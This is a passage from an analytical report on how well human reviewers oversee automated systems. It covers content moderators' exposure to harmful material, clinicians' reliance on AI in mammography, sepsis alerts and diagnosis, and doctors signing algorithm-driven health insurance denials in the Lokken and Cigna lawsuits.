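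The survey finding that more frequent exposure goes with more distress supports limiting exposure, though nobody seems to have tested a particular limit on working moderators. Rotation is harder to judge because it spreads exposure across more people. For example, instead of 50 people each spending eight hours a day on graphic videos, 100 people could spend four hours each. If harm rises in proportion to time, the total harm stays the same. Rotation reduces it only if harm grows faster than exposure, for instance because people can recover from four hours but not from eight.

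Moving moderators to milder posts may not give them much rest. Park and colleagues cite observations that professional moderators often prefer a few severe cases to a large volume of mildly offensive ones, which take more time and thought. Moderators should therefore have some say in which queues they rotate through.

A standard recommendation is 7.5 minutes' rest after every 50 minutes of review. Over an eight-hour shift that comes to about an hour, or five hours a week. According to Altiorem's summary, some supervisors threatened workers who took more than 1.5 hours of well-being breaks a week. (Ordinary breaks may have come on top of that.)

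How moderators spend their breaks may matter less. In one experiment, people who labelled videos of car accidents felt better after watching landscapes and baby animals. In another, cute and relaxing pictures did not help people moderating sexist, racist and threatening text.

Most large contractors offer counselling, but it may be poor or hard for workers to use. In the Kenyan case, Sama says support was unlimited, while moderators say they didn't have enough access to counsellors. Equidem's interviewees often found the support ineffective. *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder*, a 2002 review by Rose and colleagues, found no evidence that a single counselling session soon after a trauma prevents PTSD. There are effective treatments for people who already have PTSD, which is a reason to screen moderators regularly and to fund treatment that continues after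 they leave the job. Many of the Kenyan moderators were still ill more than a year after leaving.

### Rewriting hateful text

Blurring doesn't work on text, because a reviewer has to read an insult to judge it. Park and colleagues built HateBuffer, a tool that covers the name of the group under attack and uses an LLM to replace offensive phrases with milder ones. In one comment, Korea's "downfall" became its "embarrassing moment". Reviewers can click on a changed phrase to see the original.

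The test involved 80 Korean speakers in four groups of 20. A control group saw the original comments, a second group saw them with the targets hidden, and a third saw them with softened wording. The fourth group saw both changes and could click to reveal the originals. Everyone judged the same 100 comments from a Korean dataset, half of them hateful, and filled in questionnaires on mood and fatigue before and after. The mood score runs from –24 to +24, and higher scores mean a better mood.

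| | Control | Targets hidden | Wording softened | Both, with originals on click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood, before → after | 12.0 → 2.0 | 10.7 → 2.7 | 10.4 → 0.2 | 10.4 → –0.3 |
| Fatigue, before → after | 2.6 → 9.1 | 2.3 → 6.2 | 2.8 → 8.4 | 3.8 → 10.5 |
| Average severity rating of hateful comments (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Recall | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
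| Minutes for 100 comments | 18.1 | 18.1 | 26.1 | 25.2 |

Participants who saw altered comments rated them as less hateful, and 75% of those asked about the softened wording agreed that it had protected their well-being. In interviews, some said the tool gave them time to prepare for an insult or kept them from absorbing the writer's opinions. However, mood and fatigue worsened in every group, and the differences between groups afterwards could be due to chance.

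Park and colleagues suggest that people spent longer on each softened comment and had to work out what it had originally said, which may have cancelled the benefit. The session was also short, and participants may have rated the tool kindly because they knew what it was for. With 20 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference between two groups, roughly 0.9 standard deviations. It therefore doesn't show that rewriting comments is useless, but employers shouldn't treat moderators' approval of a tool as proof that it protects them.

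The participants were mostly in their twenties and only 11 had moderated before, so professionals might react differently. No comparison group judged 100 harmless comments, so we can't tell how much of the drop in mood came from the hateful content rather than the tedium of the task.

The paper reports a slight gain in recall, but this too could be chance, and it probably came with more deletions of harmless comments. With 50 hateful comments in the set, the averages imply that the control group deleted 31 hateful comments and about 2 harmless ones. The group with the full tool deleted about 35 hateful comments and 6 or 7 harmless ones. One participant who saw softened wording said she often imagined the worst case and deleted the comment.

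Softened wording also took 44% more time to review. In the staffing example, that would raise the number of reviewers from 32 to 46. If a company introduced the tool without lowering its quotas, moderators would have to review as many items as before, even though each took longer. The company would also have to show reviewers the original text on appeal, because users will defend the words they actually wrote.

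### Whether automation spares moderators

Software that removes graphic posts without human review spares moderators from seeing them, which is one of Meta's reasons for moving moderation to LLMs. UNI Global Union argues that AI instead adds to the burden, because moderators train the systems, check their errors and still have to identify the most disturbing content. Whether AI reduces the burden depends largely on which posts it removes before moderators see them.

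The table uses the earlier example of 12,670 flagged posts a day, with 400 decisions per reviewer. The last row assumes that an LLM correctly clears 8,000 of the harmless posts.

| What the software decides alone | Posts reviewed | Violations among them | Reviewers | Violations per reviewer per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12,670 | 2,700 | 32 | 84 |
| Removes the clearest violations | 9,573 | 600 | 24 | 25 |
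| Clears 8,000 harmless posts | 4,670 | 2,700 | 12 | 225 |

Automatic removal cuts each reviewer's exposure by about 70%. Automatic clearing nearly triples it, although the company saves more money and nobody sees any additional violations. A dozen people now do all the viewing that 32 used to share, with no harmless posts in between to give them a break. A company that automates in this way should reduce the number of decisions it expects from each person. (Not every violation is disturbing, so a real calculation would count graphic posts separately.)

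AI also changes the kind of work left to human moderators. Neumann and colleagues say moderators now mostly review borderline cases, decide appeals and label training data. Borderline cases take more thought and may be more tiring, but they aren't necessarily more graphic. Labelling can be as harmful as moderation. TIME reported in 2023 that Sama's workers in Kenya earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could train a safety filter.

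For some moderators, the only alternative to harmful work is unemployment. Even jobs in data labelling are insecure. In April 2026, Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract. Sama had already stopped moderating content for Meta, and neither company blamed automation for the layoffs. Weeks before the announcement, Swedish media had reported that Kenyan workers saw people undressing in footage they were labelling from Meta's smart glasses. PressAfrik found that some employees blamed the layoffs on colleagues they suspected of talking to the press, which is likely to discourage workers from reporting problems.

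### Fatigue, turnover and accuracy

Harm to moderators may also lead to worse decisions, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence of distress. Laboratory studies since the 1940s have found that people miss more signals the longer they keep watch. It is reasonable to expect a similar decline in moderators, though they make constant decisions rather than wait for a rare signal.

Repeated exposure could also change how moderators judge posts. Some people become numb to violence and others more sensitive to it, so moderators could start removing too few posts or too many. In the HateBuffer experiment, a control participant who read comments attacking some baseball players began to wonder whether the players really had done something wrong. This is only one person's remark, but a moderator who gradually accepts such claims might leave up more abuse.

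Turnover reduces accuracy if new moderators make more mistakes than experienced ones. Suppose, using invented error rates, that moderators get 15% of decisions wrong in their first three months and 10% afterwards. If a fifth of the team is replaced each year, about 5% of moderators are new at any time and the average error rate is 10.25%. If the whole team is replaced each year, 25% are new and the rate is 11.25%. At 12,670 posts a day, the higher turnover leads to about 127 more errors daily. The effect would be larger if the people who leave know a language or subject best.

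Contractors can replace these guesses with measurements. They already record who made each decision and when, so they could compare audited error rates by hour of the shift, type of content and months on the job.

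## Clinicians checking AI diagnoses and hospital alerts

Medicine often has independent evidence, such as a biopsy, that content moderation lacks. Researchers can therefore count the mistakes made by clinicians who use AI and compare them with the mistakes of those who don't. AI has helped clinicians find more breast cancers, but its effect on harder diagnoses is much less clear, and clinicians often follow it when it is wrong.

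### Dividing the work

The simplest arrangement uses AI as a second reader. A doctor judges a scan alone, then sees what the software found and may change her mind. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca tested this in an online simulation with 231 doctors from Turkish emergency departments (*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, 2026). Each doctor checked 20 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, then saw them again with the software's markings.

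Doctors judged an X-ray with a subtle collapse to be normal 339 times. In 211 of these cases (62%), the doctor decided to order a CT scan after seeing the software's marking. Doctors dismissed correct advice in at most 38% of the cases, since some of those who didn't order a scan may still have accepted the finding. The study shows that the software can help doctors correct their mistakes, but it didn't measure how often the software would lead them into new ones, because it used only X-rays that the software had classified correctly.

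European breast screening programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, so they can use AI to replace one reader or add a third. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, software also read each mammogram, but the radiologists could not see its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a high score from the software sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the software found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). In South Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women.

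Software can also determine how much human attention each scan gets, for example by sending only the riskier scans to two radiologists. This saves more work, but if the software scores a scan with cancer as low-risk, only one radiologist reads it.

Alerts on patient records work differently, because they appear before anyone has begun to judge the case. In the children's emergency departments described in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), a high sepsis score interrupts a nurse's work on the computer and prompts the staff to meet about the patient. If the score stays below the threshold, the staff have to notice any sepsis themselves.

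Some software works without a clinician's check. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a system for diabetic eye disease that was tested on 900 people without a specialist reviewing the images. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that such a division can work comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard screening, with two radiologists reading each mammogram, or to screening with AI.

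*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores up to 9, and two read the 7.2% with a score of 10. Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were supposed to finish their own reading before switching the marks on. They were instructed to call back every woman in roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

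The researchers showed radiologists the score early to make them more suspicious of high-risk examinations and more relaxed about low-risk ones. They expected this to reduce both missed cancers and false alarms. That works only if the scores are usually right. When an examination that shows cancer gets a low score, the only radiologist who reads it has a reason not to expect cancer.

The table combines these results with the final ones. (Doctors call recall "sensitivity", and use "recall" for asking a patient to come back.)

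| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened, did 44% fewer readings and raised almost the same number of false alarms. One radiologist doing 5,000 readings a year would need almost ten years to do the 48,444 readings saved.

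Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers would call AI screening "non-inferior" if the interval ruled out an increase of 20% or more, and its upper end, an 18% increase, is just below that limit.

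ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) says that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. But the difference is only 11 cancers and could easily be due to chance. The trial showed that AI screening was not much worse on this measure, and didn't establish that it was better.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the standard group, but only 11 fewer were found in the AI group afterwards. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet after two years doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Apart from chance, the gap of 65 has two likely explanations. Some women in the standard group may have cancers that their next screening will find, and some in the AI group may have been treated for tumours that would never have harmed them.

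The types of cancer found don't establish whether the additional cases were harmless. Low-grade tumours confined to the milk ducts are among the most likely to be harmless, and each group had only three. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive grade, from 67 to 100. Later screening rounds should help explain the increase. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

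The radiologists often disagreed with the software. They called back only 38.9% of the women with scores in the top 1%, despite their instructions. If they had called back all 3,800 women with a score of 10, the number of callbacks in the AI group would have more than tripled. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists need the final say to keep false alarms low.

This evidence comes from one country, one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. The software may also be worse at detecting some cancers. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without it, though the difference could be due to chance. A screening programme that adopts the method should track its results by type of cancer, because the total detected could rise even if detection of one type fell.

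Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing radiologists, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can quickly damage a patient's organs. Early antibiotics improve the chance of survival, so hospitals have a strong reason to use software that checks patients' records for early signs. Hundreds of US hospitals use a sepsis model from Epic, a company that sells electronic record systems.

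In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, a test by people other than its developer. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, a precision of 12%. It missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the results differ because Epic dated sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that doctors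 had already recognized. The Michigan researchers excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study.

An alert is most useful when it tells clinicians something they don't already know. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. That gives:

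6,971 ÷ 183 = 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert might have improved

If a nurse needs five minutes to check each alert, the checks take more than three hours per such patient. A hospital may well accept this for a disease that kills so many people, but it needs enough nurses to do it. The alerts could also arrive too late. In another evaluation of the same version, covering 145,885 hospital stays, the median warning time was zero minutes.

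Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version is trained on each hospital's own data and uses an international consensus definition of sepsis. It ranks patients by risk much better than the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems.

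However, precision was still low, there were many alerts, and results varied considerably between institutions. A better ranking doesn't remove the base-rate problem. The study recommends that each hospital test the model locally and silence some alerts.

The first version's AUC varied even more, from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. External tests are rare. TechTarget reports that a review of Epic's prediction tools found only 22 such studies from January 2018 to August 2025, at 34 sites, although Epic had 42% of the US acute care market in 2024.

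### Ignored alerts

Clinicians who receive many pointless alerts start to dismiss them without much thought, which is known as alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) reports that 112 primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received per visit. The study was observational, and visits with more reminders may also have involved sicker patients and less time.

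Dismissing alerts is partly a reasonable response to low precision. At 12% precision, a nurse who dismissed every alert would be right about seven times in eight. So the dismissal rate alone doesn't show how carefully staff check alerts. It is more informative to examine how often staff dismissed alerts for patients who did have sepsis, and why.

Clinicians do respond to some systems. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), another sepsis tool, prompts clinicians to evaluate each alert and confirm or dismiss it. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) reported that clinicians at five hospitals evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated.

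A related study covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at these hospitals. According to the summary in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjusting for differences between patients. If the alerts caused that difference, they saved about one life for every 30 patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed. But nobody randomly assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. They may have responded faster to patients with more obvious sepsis, or on wards with more staff, and those patients might have done better anyway.

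Alerts may work best when they go to a team that knows what to do next. Sánchez describes a randomized trial at four stroke centres, where software detected blocked brain arteries on CT scans and notified the stroke team by group message. Among 243 treated patients, the procedure to remove the clot began about 11 minutes sooner. The messaging may have contributed as much as the detection, and the trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better.

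### When the AI is wrong

Most screening mammograms are normal and most AI scores are roughly right, so radiologists in a real programme rarely receive bad advice. Researchers therefore plant errors to study how radiologists respond. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of cancer suspicion, and showed them suggestions that the researchers had written but presented as the output of a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

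Sánchez gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The table compares results after good and bad advice but doesn't include radiologists reading alone, who might have scored below 80%. In that case, the gap overstates the damage from bad suggestions. A wrong category also doesn't always change the patient's care, since some neighbouring categories lead to the same follow-up.

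Clinicians can also be misled when software fails to flag a problem. In one study, ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme each examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The comparison with unaided reading makes this study better evidence that AI made the readers worse on those cases. However, the study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

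The same thing could happen in a programme like MASAI when a low score makes the only radiologist less alert. Interval cancers did not clearly increase in MASAI, which suggests that such misses didn't outweigh the benefits overall, but individual women may still have been worse off.

Training doctors to question AI may not prevent these errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial that recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan and ran from June to August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how LLMs work and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. The other half received a version in which the researchers had planted errors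 in three of the six cases.

Doctors averaged 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, on a rubric that also covered their reasoning and proposed tests. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjusting for other factors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Even after 20 hours of training, then, doctors made many more errors when the advice was flawed. The trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse, because every participant had taken the course.

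In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. So some of what looks like excessive trust in machines may be the difficulty of rejecting any advice when you aren't sure of the answer yourself.

### What planted errors can show

These experiments show that doctors can be misled, including experienced and trained ones. They don't show how often it happens in hospitals, because the researchers chose the error rate. The average in Qazi and colleagues' trial, for instance, mixes three clean cases with three flawed ones. If the doctors did as well as the other group on the clean cases, their score on the flawed ones must have been:

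2 × 73.3% − 84.9% = 61.7%

That is about 23 points lower than with good advice. If the AI were wrong in one case out of 20 instead of one out of two, the same susceptibility to bad advice would lower the average by only about 1.2 points. Correct advice in the other 19 cases could easily make up for that.

But the damage per error might not stay the same. People check less carefully when a system is nearly always right, so they could be more likely to miss each mistake a very accurate AI makes. On the other hand, participants in an experiment have less reason to be careful because no patient is at risk, and they can't repeat a test or ask a colleague for help.

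The type of error also matters. When a model fails on a blurred scan that the doctor would also have misread, following its advice does little additional harm. Wrong advice can do more harm in a study, because researchers can plant an error in a case that most doctors would have solved alone. To measure its own risk, a hospital should plant errors like those its software makes and compare the results with unaided readings of the same cases.

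### When good advice doesn't help

Doctors can also fail to benefit from an AI that is more accurate than they are. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. Graders who didn't know each doctor's group scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

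The median score was 76% with the LLM and 74% without. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large average benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The surviving transcripts of all 22 sessions confirm that the doctors used the model, so they must have lost much of its advantage in the process.

One possible reason is that the doctors had no training in prompting the model, while the researchers had refined their own prompts over several attempts. The doctors may also have settled on a diagnosis early and dismissed suggestions that contradicted it. The trial didn't test either explanation. The scoring may also have favoured the model, since it gave points for writing down the evidence for and against three diagnoses. An LLM does this in seconds, while a doctor with five cases to finish may leave out something she knows.

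Sánchez suggests that AI helps more with images because its output is easier to check. A radiologist can look at the spot that software circles on a mammogram, but checking an LLM's proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis alone. If Sánchez is right, a more accurate LLM won't automatically make doctors more accurate, because they still can't tell which suggestions to accept. This remains a hypothesis, since no trial has isolated the effect of checking difficulty.

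A later trial by some of the same researchers, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), had more encouraging results. In it, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients, for example whether to treat at once or order another test. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional sources, but they also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may explain some of the gain. Together, the two trials suggest that whether doctors benefit from using the model depends on the task.

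Both trials used written cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM in working clinics at two hospitals in western China, with 111 specialists and 2,069 patients. The chatbot interviewed patients before their consultations and wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests. Consultations were 28.7% shorter (3.14 minutes, down from 4.41), and patients found communication easier.

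To check for automation bias, the researchers tested whether a classifier could tell the notes of doctors who had received a full report from the notes of those who hadn't. It did little better than chance. The researchers plausibly take this as evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but the same result would appear if doctors paid little attention to the reports, which they read for an average of 15 seconds. A comparison of whole groups of notes could also miss an occasional copied mistake. The finding is reassuring about large changes in how the doctors worked, but it is weak evidence of what they would do with a bad report.

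### Loss of skill

Doctors who rely on AI every day may get worse at working without it. This would matter when the software is down, when they move to a hospital that doesn't have it, and whenever they have to notice its mistakes.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software that highlights possible growths on the screen helps doctors find them. Sánchez reports that in one randomized trial of 685 patients, it raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

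*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines how doctors who had got used to AI software performed without it. It compares unassisted colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

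The size of the drop is worrying, but the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI. Patients may have differed between the two periods, and something else at the centres may have changed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, commenting for the Science Media Centre, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. A heavier workload could have made the doctors less thorough.

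Another of the study's figures supports this objection. In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, lower than their unassisted rate before the software was introduced. Since randomized trials show that the software increases detection, a general change in patients or workload seems a plausible part of the explanation, though loss of skill could still account for the rest. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal and found no other direct evidence of skill loss.

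MASAI can't show whether using AI weakens radiologists' unaided reading of mammograms, because the same 16 radiologists read for both groups. They rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with AI or without it. If AI had weakened their unaided reading, the standard group's results would have been worse and AI would have looked better by comparison. The standard group's detection rate shows no obvious sign of this, as it was 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 80,000 women and 5.0 in the full trial. But the regular sessions without AI may have kept the radiologists in practice, and radiologists at a hospital that uses AI for every mammogram would not have such sessions.

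A better study would randomly assign doctors to start using AI now or a year later, and test both groups without it at regular intervals. It should include trainees, who may be more vulnerable because they could come to depend on the software before learning to work alone. Hospitals can also track radiologists' unaided accuracy over time by having them record their own judgment before they see the AI's score or marks, and each patient still gets the benefit of both readings.

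## Checking automated health insurance denials

The doctor who signs a denial for a health insurer usually doesn't meet the patient. She decides from a file whether the insurer will pay, and software or other staff may have prepared that file. Her decision can still determine what treatment the patient gets, because many people can't afford care that their insurer won't cover. Two American lawsuits accuse large insurers of making this review a formality.

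Much of the evidence concerns Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer keeps more money if it pays for less care. This incentive existed before AI, and it affects the people who check the software as well as those who design it.

### How software leads to a denial

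Insurers review care before it starts (prior authorization), while it continues, and after the bill arrives. UnitedHealth uses nH Predict while care continues, to estimate how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital, for example in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, the tool bases its estimate on a comparison with a database of about six million other patients. The estimate leads to a denial if the insurer relies on it to tell the patient when payment will stop.

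Such an estimate describes how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from what this patient needs. Someone with a healthy spouse and a ground-floor bedroom can go home earlier than someone with neither. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a Stanford University policy brief, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) point out that health records often lack information about a patient's support at home. They also warn that a model trained on an insurer's past decisions can repeat the mistakes in them.

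Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", applies a fixed rule to bills for care patients have already had. It checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna covers the test or procedure. An insurer might pay for a vitamin D test if the patient has a bone disease but not if the only diagnosis is tiredness. If the diagnosis qualifies, Cigna pays. Otherwise, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors, called medical directors, to sign the denial.

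Medicare Advantage insurers must also have a medical director who is responsible for the clinical accuracy of every decision about whether care is medically necessary. The central dispute in both lawsuits is what the doctors did before the insurer issued a denial.

### The Lokken case

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and another family sued the company in November 2023. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict model to override patients' own doctors despite knowing that it had a 90% error rate, and that the company kept using it because only about 0.2% of members appeal.

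UnitedHealth has said nH Predict is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions. The company says those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of each member's plan, according to DistilINFO.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed the breach of contract claims against UnitedHealth to proceed. According to a later order in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken*, those claims cover only breaches of the plan's Evidence of Coverage, the document that tells members what they are entitled to. So the case depends less on the model's accuracy than on whether UnitedHealth kept its promises about how it would make coverage decisions. If the company promised members that a doctor would decide, using even a very accurate model instead could breach the contract.

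The plaintiffs then asked for UnitedHealth's internal documents. A magistrate judge ruled on seven categories of these documents in the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. According to National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026), she granted in full the requests about the tool's development and use and the company's oversight of AI. The plaintiffs can therefore investigate whether the tool "was designed to supplant physician decision-making".

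Accounts of the rest of the order differ. National Law Review says the judge refused the requests about nH Predict's financial benefits and about staff incentives for using it. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* says the judge granted six of the seven categories at least in part. DistilINFO says UnitedHealth must produce documents linking its purchase of naviHealth, the company that developed nH Predict, to savings on care.

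The order gives the plaintiffs access to evidence but doesn't decide who is right. In May 2026 the court reset the timetable for class certification, the decision on whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgment.

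### Staff targets tied to the prediction

HEALTH CARE un-covered says that internal documents from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, set a 2023 target for staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days nH Predict had projected. Staff who missed the target allegedly risked discipline.

For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, nobody could add even one day without missing it. If it applied to an employee's total, someone with 50 such patients could add:

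50 × 20 days × 1% = 10 days

Two patients who each needed another week would exceed that. The employee would then have to end other patients' care early to make up for it.

Under such a target, a doctor with full authority to override the prediction might rarely use it. Employees would have a reason to describe patients as ready to leave, and the doctor might see only their description. UnitedHealth could answer the allegation with records of how often patients stayed longer than predicted and what happened to the staff responsible. If National Law Review is right that the judge refused the request about incentives, the plaintiffs may need other evidence for this part of their case.

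### PxDx and the 1.2-second review

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, and had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In total, that comes to:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

Cigna's doctors denied about 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor could do that in 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. At five minutes per claim, the same denials would take 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Most of the claims got no individual attention, even if the time was spread unevenly. For example, a doctor who studied one claim for ten minutes and signed 499 others instantly would also average 1.2 seconds. The lawsuit against Cigna alleges that the company's doctors signed denials in batches.

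Cigna has said that PxDx is simple code-matching and not AI, that it helps doctors get paid faster, and that it can't deny anyone care because the patient has already been treated. The last point distinguishes PxDx from nH Predict, though the patient may still have to pay the bill.

The patient's record may contain a reason for the test that the codes don't show, but a doctor who never opens the record can't find it. The plan may also have promised members that a doctor would judge their claims, whether or not that would change the result.

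On 31 March 2025, a federal court in California ruled on the insurer's request to dismiss the case. (The law firm Reed Smith's summary of the ruling doesn't name the insurer, but the court, date and allegations match the Cigna case.) The insurer argued that the plan allowed it to use an algorithm. The court disagreed because the plan required a medical director to make any denial. The court let members sue for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in their interest, but dismissed other legal claims, including those of members whose bills had not gone through the algorithm.

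Reed Smith thinks the court in effect decided the merits, partly because the insurer had said its medical directors adopted the tool's recommendations without reviewing the records. That reading may go too far, since a court at this stage normally assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class of 3 million members (Hoff 2026, Law360).

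### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The 90% "error rate" in the Lokken complaint is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. HealthExec links this figure to appeals before federal administrative law judges, a stage few cases reach.

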